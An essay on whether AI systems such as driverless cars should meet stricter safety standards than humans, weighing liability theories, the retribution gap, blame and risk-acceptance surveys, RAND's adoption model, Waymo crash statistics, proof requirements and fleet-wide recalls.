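Ayres and Balkin's argument makes the law stricter for AI only where the law is lenient with humans. Where people must already meet an objective standard, AI would have to meet the same one. A driver must take reasonable care, so the company behind a driverless car must do so too. A financial adviser who owes clients the highest level of care owes them the same care after handing the work to a program. Under this argument, companies cannot lower their obligations by replacing staff with software, but the software does not have to outperform the staff.

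Reasonable care could sometimes require better-than-human performance. If a cheap sensor would let a car detect a pedestrian whom no human driver could have seen, leaving it out might be careless. But the sensor would be worth fitting because it is cheap and prevents injuries, whether or not the car could be punished.

The liberty argument has a difficulty, because Ayres and Balkin insist that the people behind an AI system should be liable, and those people do have liberty. A developer afraid of lawsuits might prevent its chatbot from discussing political corruption at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts do not usually give a speaker extra protection just because the audience wants to listen. This addresses the rights of the chatbot's users, but the developer still has a reason to block true statements along with false ones. The liberty argument is more convincing for something like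 the Philadelphia tip, since a company loses little valuable freedom by having to keep its test models off a police website.

### Freedom and responsibility

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke begin with a theory of why the state may punish people. On this theory, people in a society have a right to act without interference, and in return they must respect the same right in others. Someone who fails to respect it forfeits part of their own right, so the state may lock them up. From this, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke infer that an agent has no right to act freely if it cannot respect other people's rights and nobody can blame or punish it for violating them. They apply this to small children and people with severe mental disorders as well as to machines.

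Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think it would be hasty to ban autonomous machines until somebody can hold the machines responsible, because nobody knows how long that would take and the machines have large benefits. They propose that users lend a machine their own right to act and answer for how the machine uses it. They compare the user to a manager who hires a data analyst and gives her access to sensitive files. If the analyst leaks them by mistake, the manager must answer for having given her access.

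The user meant no harm and was not careless, so they bear a limited kind of responsibility, like that of someone who helps an old man load a sofa into his car and later learns that the man was stealing it.

Neither the ban nor the loan of rights leads to a safety margin. If only agents that are open to blame may act freely, no safety record would qualify a car, because a car ten times safer than a human driver is no more open to blame than one that is only as safe as the driver. If a user satisfies the condition on the car's behalf, no shortfall remains for extra safety to make up. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make a similar point against philosophers who would treat a machine's harms as mere accidents once the risk is low enough. They point out that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues is judged no less harshly when she does something wrong.

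They do mention safety in a footnote, which assumes that the user had a good reason to use the machine and that the machine was relatively safe. This implies some minimum standard of performance, since lending one's rights to a dangerous machine would be reckless, but it gives no reason to set that standard above human performance.

Their starting point is also too strong. The boy in Orchard v Lee was free to run around the courtyard even though the court did not hold him to an adult's standard, and a six-year-old in Germany may play outside even though she is not legally responsible for any damage she causes. Adults mainly keep children away from dangerous things such as cars and machinery. Danger therefore explains the limits on children's freedom better than the difficulty of blaming children does.

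Making the user responsible can also put the burden on the wrong person. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect customers who must answer for their machines to choose safer ones, which would encourage manufacturers to improve them. This could work for a hospital buying diagnostic software. But someone hailing a driverless taxi cannot assess its software, so it would make more sense to treat the taxi company as the user. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's definition of a user allows this because it includes companies and states.

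### Risks that run one way

*The Domain of Torts* describes another idea about fairness, from the legal scholar George Fletcher. Two motorists on the same road endanger each other about equally, so neither treats the other unfairly by driving normally. A risk is "non-reciprocal" when it is clearly greater than the ordinary risks that people impose on one another. On Fletcher's view, whoever imposes such a risk should pay for the harm that results.

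In the article's example, Arnold puts up a bouncy castle for his daughter's birthday. The castle takes off and does $2,000 of damage to Victoria's porch. Such accidents happen about once in a hundred times, so the expected damage is only $20, far less than the fun is worth. If bouncy castles are common in the neighbourhood, Arnold owes nothing, because the neighbours expose one another to the same risk. Otherwise he must pay the full $2,000, even if preventing the accident would have cost more than $20.

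The idea of one-sided risk fits the law on animals much better than blamelessness does. A tiger's keeper exposes his neighbours to a danger they do not impose on him. Many uses of AI are similarly one-sided. A bank's software can wrongly refuse someone a mortgage, and the applicant can do nothing comparable to the bank. A reckless motorist may die in the crash, whereas an empty driverless car has nobody inside to be hurt. The people at risk would have the same complaint even if the software could feel remorse and go to prison.

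But non-reciprocal risk is not unique to AI. A human loan officer puts applicants at risk while facing little risk from them, and a lorry driver does the same to cyclists. A driverless car that is no more dangerous than an ordinary car imposes only an ordinary risk, so its owner would owe nothing extra under Fletcher's test. Where the risk is greater, the usual remedy is to compensate the victims, which does not require a stricter performance standard.

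*The Domain of Torts* argues that American courts apply this test only when the benefits of an activity are purely private, as at Arnold's party. When the public benefits too, they weigh the burden of precautions against the harm. For example, a briefcase fell from an aeroplane's overhead compartment and seriously injured a passenger. The airline could have refitted its compartments, but only by grounding planes and cancelling flights that passengers wanted. In 1873 a New York judge likewise reasoned that people whom factories and railways had accidentally harmed should not be compensated, because they shared in "the general good". A driverless taxi service also carries the public, so courts would presumably treat it like the airline and weigh care against harm much as Shavell does.

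This reasoning is less convincing when the people at risk do not share the benefit. An airline passenger wants to fly, but a pedestrian may never take a driverless taxi. Suppose that human drivers injure 60 people in vehicles and 40 pedestrians over a given distance, and that driverless cars would injure 20 people in vehicles and 50 pedestrians. The total would fall from 100 to 70, so the cars would easily pass a test based on the average. But pedestrians would suffer 25 per cent more injuries, while all the gains would go to people in vehicles.

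A regulator that took non-reciprocal risk seriously could refuse to approve the cars until they injured no more than 40 pedestrians. That limit would only match human performance, but it would protect pedestrians, whose injuries the overall average hides. If the regulator also thought that pedestrians should share in the gains, it would have to set the limit below 40, which would add a safety margin. The size of that margin would depend on how much of the improvement pedestrians should receive, not on whether anyone could punish the software.

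## What is lost when nobody can be blamed, and how large a margin that supports

Suppose a driverless taxi and a human driver each break a pedestrian's leg, and both victims get the same medical care and compensation. The human driver's victim may see the driver convicted, while the taxi's victim may get only a letter from the company. Many people would say the taxi's victim has lost something, even if no threat of punishment could have prevented either crash. This claim is the moral half of premise 3, and a defender of the safety margin can argue that machines should injure fewer people to make up for the loss.

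### The retribution gap

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), describes the problem in six steps.

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people want to blame and punish that agent or whoever is responsible for it. Many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots, or the people who make them.
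4. Often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
5. If people are looking for someone who deserves punishment and no such person exists, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore create retribution gaps.

For the first step, Danaher cites experiments in which people give up something of their own to punish those who break a group's rules. When choosing a penalty, they give more weight to how blameworthy the offender was than to how well the penalty would deter others. The fourth step relies partly on the responsibility-gap argument that makers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do. Danaher adds that large teams build sophisticated robots, so each member would deserve only a small share of the blame, however serious the harm.

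Money does not solve the problem, even if a legislature guarantees victims compensation through strict liability or a public insurance fund. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks fined.

He also concedes a point that weakens the case for a safety margin. If nobody deserves punishment for an accident, no deserved punishment has been missed, so a strict retributivist has no objection. She might even prefer an accident caused by a machine, with nobody at fault, to one in which a careless human driver injures someone and escapes deserved punishment.

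Danaher therefore looks for the damage elsewhere. People who badly want a culprit may blame someone innocent, such as a programmer who took every precaution. They may also lose respect for a legal system that never finds anyone to punish, and some may take revenge themselves. The third consequence he describes is an opportunity for those who want courts to focus on preventing harm, because the public may be readier to listen to them.

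Danaher considers two ways to close the gap. One is to let people blame the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. But companies could then avoid blame by designing robots that attract it. The other is to make senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. As a warning, Danaher cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal sentenced to death for his soldiers' war crimes although he had lost contact with them and allegedly did not know about the crimes. Danaher also worries that so strict a rule could delay self-driving cars that would save lives.

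### Whether the desire to punish is evidence of anything

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that people will want to punish someone but denies that this is any reason to do it. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. Anger makes punishment seem right in itself, whatever its results. On Wiegman's account, humans evolved this tendency because punishment had useful results, such as deterring harm. They would therefore feel that punishment was right in itself whether or not it was, so the feeling is not evidence that anyone deserves to suffer.

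Kraaijeveld gives an example from Arizona of where the feeling can lead. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian there, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, and people near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had nothing to do with Herzberg's death. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be sure why people attacked the vans, but the attacks look like the scapegoating that Danaher feared. Kraaijeveld thinks people should train themselves out of such reactions, for example by rehearsing the thought that retribution is the wrong response when a robot has done harm and nobody is to blame.

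He says that retribution might be justified on other grounds, and his argument does not rule this out. The argument also applies to human offenders. If anger is not evidence that a robot's maker deserves punishment, it is not evidence that a drunk driver does either, so the driver's victim has gained less from the conviction than it seemed.

But the victim's distress remains. Someone terrified of flying suffers even on a safe flight, and the airline has some reason to care about that. Likewise, a parent whose child has died may suffer more because nobody can be held responsible, even if the wish for a culprit proves nothing about justice. Rehearsing a sentence might work for a bystander, but it is a lot to ask of the parent.

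### Whom people blame

Philosophers often assume that people would find it absurd to blame a machine. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people and excluded those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers, which left 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In half the scenarios the pilot was an experienced human, and in the other half it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. Each participant read one version and rated the moral responsibility of the pilot, human or AI, and of the general who sent the aircraft, on a scale from 1 to 7.

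Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but still rated it above the middle of the scale on average, though in Japan the rating was not reliably different from the middle. They blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending the human, but less than they blamed the human pilot for dropping the bomb. The average for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions. If participants had thought that nobody was responsible for what the AI did, that average should have been close to 1.

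The experiment supports Danaher's claim that people will look for someone to blame, but it also shows that they readily find someone, though not a target philosophers would consider fair. It concerned a deliberate war crime, however, and people may react differently to a car that fails to detect a cyclist. It also measured views about responsibility, not punishment.

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) did ask about punishment. They gave each of 3,315 Americans, recruited online, a story about harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, participants wanted an average punishment of 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to be demographically representative, gave similar results.

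The participants did not think punishing a machine would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated punishment −0.75 as a deterrent and −0.89 as retribution. They also opposed letting machines own anything that a court could take away. They were more hopeful that a machine could learn from its mistakes, at 0.55, but those who believed this most strongly did not support punishment any more than the others did. Many did not want the machine punished at all.

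People sometimes punish a machine at their own expense. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program divided money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own share so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

It is unclear whether punishing a company would satisfy people who are angry with its machine. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mulligan's argument that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by somebody else's punishment, but Lima and colleagues' participants also wanted to punish the manufacturers and others connected with the machine. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, a British survey, 110 of 146 respondents said that the hospital should be responsible if an AI working without a doctor or nurse misread a scan.

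### Turning the loss into a margin

To derive a safety margin from this loss, a regulator has to compare it with the harm of the accident itself. Let *H* be the harm an accident does, and *G* the further loss when nobody properly answers for it. Let *a* be the chance that someone receives a proper sanction when a human causes the accident, and *b* the chance when a machine does. The average loss per accident is then *H* + (1 − *a*)*G* for humans and *H* + (1 − *b*)*G* for machines. Machines do no more damage overall than humans if

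machine accident rate ÷ human accident rate ≤ (*H* + (1 − *a*)*G*) ÷ (*H* + (1 − *b*)*G*)

The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *G*. It assumes that the accidents are equally severe, that each one calls for a sanction, and that sanctions cause no harm or expense. It leaves out deterrence because the measured human rate already reflects its effect.

It also assumes that sparing one person can make up for another person's loss. If machines injure 80 people where humans would have injured 100, then 20 people escape injury, but the 80 who are injured have nobody to blame.

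| *G* | *a* | *b* | Highest acceptable ratio | How much safer the machine must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25*H* | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.25*H* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.25*H* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | No safer |
| *H* | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| *H* | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 25% |

In the first row, every human who causes an accident is properly sanctioned, and nobody is when a machine causes one. Neither assumption is realistic. The human driver in the Cruise crash fled, and *a* falls whenever the police fail to find such a driver. A driverless taxi carries its company's name, which raises *b*, at least for victims who would accept a sanction on the company. If *b* is as high as *a*, no margin follows, however much people care about punishment.

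The value of *a* also limits the margin. If *b* is zero, the acceptable ratio cannot fall below 1 − *a*, no matter how large *G* is. So if half of all human culprits escape sanction, this argument cannot justify requiring machines to be more than twice as safe as humans.

To estimate *G*, one could ask the pedestrian with the broken leg how much worse an injury she would accept in return for seeing someone convicted. If she would accept one that was a quarter worse, *G* is 0.25*H*. *G* would equal *H* if she would accept a second broken leg, but very few people would. For serious injuries, then, *G* is probably smaller than *H*, and even having no chance of seeing anyone punished would not justify a margin as large as a factor of two. *G* may exceed *H* for some lesser harms. If a bank refuses a woman a small loan because of her race, she may care more about an official finding that the bank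 wronged her than about the loan.

A strict retributivist who counts a loss only when someone who deserves punishment escapes it gets a different answer, because a machine accident for which nobody was at fault involves no such loss. With *G* at 0.25*H* and half of human culprits escaping punishment, she should accept machines that cause 12.5 per cent more accidents than humans. Few people would want that rule, which suggests that most people who worry about the retribution gap care about how victims feel as well as about desert.

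A legislature could raise *b* instead of demanding fewer accidents. If *a* is 1 and *G* is 0.25*H*, raising *b* from 0 to 0.8 reduces the required improvement from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent. The legislature could do this by, for example, requiring each company to name a manager who must answer for its system. But punishing a manager who could not have prevented the accident would repeat what Danaher thinks went wrong in Yamashita's case, and would not count as a proper sanction.

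### What people say they would tolerate

When researchers ask people how safe an AI system should be, the answers often imply a much larger margin. On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an AI system to diagnose arthritis from knee X-rays, the system got its first patient wrong. The team was surprised at how sceptical this made them, so they held an informal phone poll at a morning meeting to ask colleagues what error rate they would accept (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*). The 44 staff whose answers they analysed, who may have included secretaries as well as radiologists, would accept an average error rate of 11.3 per cent from humans and 6.8 per cent from AI.

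If the whole difference was due to blame, and *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the ratio of 6.8 to 11.3 implies that *G* is about 0.66*H*. Having nobody to blame for a misread X-ray would then be about two-thirds as bad as the misreading.

The figure is sensitive to one outlier, whom the researchers excluded. This person would have accepted 30 per cent from humans and 80 per cent from AI, and including them reduces *G* to about 0.39*H*.

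People have demanded larger margins in surveys about driving. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and analysed both sets of answers. Each participant considered either human-driven or self-driving vehicles and said whether various levels of risk were acceptable, such as one death a year per 10,000 people. The researchers calculated how much lower the risk from self-driving vehicles had to be for the same share of people to accept it.

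| Who answered | Type of harm | How many times as safe AI must be | *G* if blame were the whole reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish radiology staff | Misread knee X-ray | 1.7 | 0.66*H* |
| Chinese participants | Death | 4.7 | 3.7*H* |
| South Korean participants | Death | 5.5 | 4.5*H* |
| Chinese participants | Injury | 2.4 | 1.4*H* |
| South Korean participants | Injury | 4.0 | 3.0*H* |
| Both groups | Damage to property only | 3.5 | 2.5*H* |

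The researchers summarise the demand for deaths as four to five times as safe, which would make *G* three to four times *H*. It is hard to believe that anyone thinks this, since a bereaved family would have to regard the lack of a culprit as worse than three further deaths. The figure for property is just as strange, because few people want a driver punished for denting a car, and an owner whose insurer pays for the repair has lost little.

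The formula also does not easily produce such large demands, so something other than blame must explain most of the demand. With *b* at zero, a machine would have to be five times as safe only if more than 80 per cent of human culprits received a proper sanction.

### Whether blame is the reason

The Danish researchers suggest that staff mistrusted the system and feared unfamiliar kinds of error, and that people forgive colleagues they know and like. They do not mention punishment as an explanation. If they are right, staff tolerated more human mistakes because they were willing to forgive a colleague, which is almost the opposite of tolerating them because a colleague could be punished.

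Trust seems to matter in driving too. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding in either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving taxi, each as safe as the average human driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving taxi, trusted it less, and felt more fear and dread at the thought of riding in it, but only the difference in trust helped to explain the difference in acceptance. A survey of 273 South Korean students gave the same result. However, the researchers did not ask about blame, and people might trust a human driver more partly because the driver could go to prison.

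The researchers also tested the fivefold figure by describing a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver to 120 more South Koreans. This group found its risk as acceptable as the earlier group had found that of an ordinary human taxi, which the researchers take as confirmation. But the researchers did not test a taxi that was only twice as safe. It might have done just as well, since acceptance of a self-driving taxi with no safety advantage had been only about half a point lower on the ten-point scale.

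A better test is to compare the safety people demand of self-driving cars with the safety they demand of human drivers. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed a representative sample of Americans, 1,745 of whom answered the main questions. Half said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about an Uber or Lyft driver whose safety record was available. A court can punish that driver, so if people demanded safer self-driving cars mainly because nobody could be blamed for a crash, they should have demanded much less safety from the human driver.

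People demanded a high level of safety from both self-driving cars and human drivers. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than average, and no more people would ride with a human driver who was equally safe. People were clearly more willing to ride with the human only when both were 75 or 90 per cent safer than average. In a second survey, which ranked drivers from worst to best, people also preferred the human when both ranked at the halfway point, though mainly if they did not rate themselves above it. Blame could account for some of this preference, but so could a general dislike of leaving decisions to algorithms.

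People's opinion of their own driving predicted their answers much better than age or sex did. The typical respondent thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Nees likewise argues in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (2019) that "safer than a human driver" may not satisfy most drivers, because they think they are better than average.

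Most drivers could be right that they are safer than average, since a few terrible ones can cause a large share of the accidents. But Shariff and colleagues' second survey asked people what percentage of other drivers they were safer than, and people overrated themselves there too, since a majority cannot be in the safer half.

More recent research also suggests that blame isn't the main reason people are wary of automated driving. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, found in a national American survey that people who were more enthusiastic about AI in general had a better opinion of its driving. They also cite Agarwal and De Freitas, who found that consumers want less automation in their own cars than in other people's because they think highly of their own driving. If people mainly wanted someone to punish, they should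 have been at least as worried about automation in other people's cars, which might hit them.

*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* (2026) reports how people with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. They cared much less about whether a human or an AI made the decision, and hardly at all about which of them checked it. Some patients, though, wrote that nobody should use AI for this at all.

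None of these studies varied whether anyone could be punished. Researchers could do so by telling half the participants that a named executive would face prosecution if the company's carelessness caused a crash, and the other half that nobody would. If being able to blame someone affects how much safety people demand, the first group should accept a less safe car than the second.

### What survey answers can justify

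Surveys are good evidence of what might happen if a company launched a self-driving car only slightly safer than the average driver. Many people would refuse to ride in it, and they might turn against the technology after the first deaths. A regulator has reason to consider both reactions.

But a regulator should ask why people demand a given level of safety before making it the standard. Someone who overrates their own driving may demand a very safe self-driving car because they wrongly believe that a moderately safe one would put them in more danger. A legal standard based on this mistake would also keep the car from bad drivers who would be safer in it. People who want a safer car can decline to ride, but pedestrians can't opt out of the risk, so the regulator should give their views more weight than those of potential passengers.

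Mistrust is often more reasonable. The participants in these surveys had to trust the stated safety figures, and outside a survey the figures usually come from the company seeking permission. Waymo's 94 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes would satisfy even a fivefold demand, but according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), companies report their data in such different ways that there is no common standard for comparing them. People who doubt such figures have a good argument for stricter proof requirements, such as common reporting rules and independent checks. A safety requirement five times as strict would not help them if they don't believe the company's numbers.

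Liu and colleagues say that their figures are not meant for immediate use in regulation and that the acceptable level of risk is a political question. Voters may choose a large margin for reasons of their own, but on present evidence the lack of anyone to punish would justify only a small part of it.

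## What a stricter margin costs in delayed benefits

Suppose human drivers in a small country cause 100 deaths a year. Driverless cars would cause 60 a year if they took over all the driving today, and an improved version, ready in three years, would cause 20. If the regulator waits for the improved version, 300 people will die over those three years instead of 180, which is 120 more deaths. Premise 5 of the argument for a safety margin is that the gain from a stricter performance bar outweighs losses like this one.

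Early release can still be the worse choice if it causes a scandal. Suppose that an accident with the first version turns the public against driverless cars just as the improved version is ready, and everybody goes back to driving. The improved version would have saved 80 lives a year, so early release is the worse choice if the backlash lasts more than 18 months. If the chance of such a scandal is only one in four, the backlash would have to last more than six years to make early release the worse bet.

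Real fleets start small, which strengthens the case for waiting. If the first cars do only a tenth of the driving, they save 12 lives in three years. A scandal that delayed full use of the improved version by about eight weeks would cancel that gain.

The harm from waiting also depends on how strict the bar is. Suppose now that the cars improve steadily from 60 deaths a year to 20 over the three years, whether or not anyone uses them, and that they take over all the driving as soon as they meet the bar.

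| Performance bar | Deaths allowed per year | Wait | Lives lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 100 | None | 0 |
| 20% safer | 80 | None | 0 |
| Twice as safe | 50 | 9 months | 34 |
| Five times as safe | 20 | 3 years | 180 |

A margin causes delay only when it alone keeps a system out of use. The lack of a culprit might justify a 20 per cent margin if victims valued a conviction at a quarter of their injury, but that margin causes no delay here because the cars already meet it. The fivefold margin that people asked for in surveys does cause delay, which results in 180 more deaths.

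### The RAND model

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a fuller version of this calculation, built at the American research organisation RAND. The user chooses how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, whether owners can upgrade old ones, how much people drive, and how the safety of ordinary cars will change. The model then estimates road deaths each year with and without driverless cars.

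Kalra and Groves compared three policies for the United States, which would allow autonomous vehicles once they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10 per cent policy would save more lives over 15 years than the stricter ones in nearly all the conditions that the researchers tried. Over 30 years it would do so in all of them, in many cases by more than half a million lives.

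RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In the first, Americans can buy autonomous cars in 2020 that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars are about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and do 80 per cent of the country's driving by 2060. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

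The early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones. Most of the extra 520,000 lives are therefore saved because people switch sooner, and fairly few because the cars improve faster.

The model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions and does not predict adoption or improvement, so the agreement among 500 scenarios is less impressive than it sounds. The listed inputs also do not include a public backlash, though a user could imitate one by slowing adoption. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the right safety bar was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The British government has also had to weigh this trade-off. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles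 and said this had not influenced the research.

### What has happened since

No driverless car was on sale in 2020, though Waymo opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix that year. By June 2026 its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), or about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. Adoption has therefore been far slower than RAND's first scenario assumed, and regulators are not the only reason. Companies also have to build the cars and persuade people to ride in them. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, attributes part of the delay to drivers' mistaken belief that they are all better than average, which a looser performance standard would not change.

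The RAND researchers thought it implausible that cars would become much safer without widespread use. Waymo's cars seem to have done so with a fleet of a few thousand. This weakens one argument for releasing mediocre cars to everybody, since developers can apparently learn much of what they need from a limited fleet. But people still lose the benefit of safer cars in the years before they can use them.

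The backlash has also been narrower than Kalra feared. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say in *Rise of the machines* that the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023 were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. But Waymo, a competitor, increased its driverless mileage in San Francisco, where the Cruise crash happened, from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. A death caused by the largest fleet might do more damage, though.

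### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury and 93 per cent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians.

The human crash rates come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways. It raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32 per cent of them go unreported, but it doesn't adjust the rate for serious ones. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

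Waymo compares itself with human drivers by counting the vehicles involved in crashes, rather than the crashes themselves, for both groups. The average police-recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

The baseline is the average across all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo also has a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it cannot derive a crash rate from the model because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. If such drivers had half as many serious crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's reduction relative to them would still be about 90 per cent.

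Critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo or its research partners. Quartz adds that the cars drive on roads Waymo has already mapped, and that severe crashes are too rare to provide a large sample.

Teoh and colleagues' study, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), partly addresses the first criticism, though it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures. The researchers read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The cars were therefore about three times as safe, which would meet a twofold margin but not a fivefold one.

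The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 per cent in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes, but their different baselines probably also help explain the gap. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo compared itself with drivers in the parts of the city its cars use.

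Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside to hurt, which helps to explain why injury crashes fell by even more, 81 per cent. For cyclists, the study found a crash rate 19 per cent higher than human drivers', but this is based on three crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 per cent lower than the human rate to more than three times as high.

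We can infer little from these results about Waymo's competitors, which do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. A legislature that set a fivefold margin because Waymo seemed able to meet it might keep out a rival that was twice as safe as human drivers.

### A higher bar and a heavier burden of proof

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough to support one. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates that a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher than that. The same arithmetic gave 3 million miles for a limit of one injury per million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. At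 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about 16 months.

Raising the burden of proof to 99 per cent confidence increases the distance to about 420 million miles, or two years at Waymo's pace. Raising the safety bar to five times as safe as human drivers, at 95 per cent confidence, increases it to about 1.4 billion miles, or more than six and a half years. A car that is only twice as safe as human drivers should not pass that bar, however far it drives.

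Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail the 275-million-mile test, because it would have only about a 22 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death.

A fairer test would allow some deaths and ask whether the rate was convincingly below the human one. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance is

*n* = *r*₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*r*₀ − *r*₁))²

where *r*₀ is the human death rate and *r*₁ is the fleet's true rate. The 1.645 limits the risk of approving a car no better than human drivers to 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives a better car an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the fleet's death rate is 20 per cent below the human one, it must drive more than 11 billion miles, which would take Waymo over 50 years at its present pace. If the rate is only 5 per cent lower, the distance is 215 billion miles. By the time anyone had finished, the human rate would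 have changed as well. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013.

A regulator can therefore create a large safety margin by accident. If it requires only that cars be safer than human drivers but insists on statistical proof about deaths, only cars that are far safer can pass within a few years.

More evidence has some value because the regulator could be wrong about the car. In the first example, waiting another year to study the version that should cause 60 deaths results in 40 more deaths if the estimate is right. If there is a one in ten chance that the estimate is badly wrong, the wait is worthwhile only if the car would in that case cause more than 460 deaths a year and nobody would take it off the road sooner.

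Regulators can get useful evidence without waiting for decades. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot schemes, and rules that change as evidence comes in. Injuries are also much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet was at least as safe as human drivers by that measure. Simulation can supply some evidence too. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is a good sign, but a simulation can only test the car against dangers that somebody thought to include.

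### When waiting is worth it

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of cars driving into freeway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The recall covered almost its entire American fleet, and every recalled car had the fault (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, so the fleet still had a similar fault five months after the first recall.

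A self-driving fleet can have an excellent safety record and still be at risk of a fault that affects every car at once. Human drivers make plenty of mistakes, but they do not all start making the same one overnight. Suppose a national fleet causes 30 deaths in a normal year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of receiving a faulty update that kills 3,000 more people. Its true average is 60 deaths a year, but there is a 97 per cent chance that three years will pass without the faulty update, and the fleet will then look twice as safe as it is.

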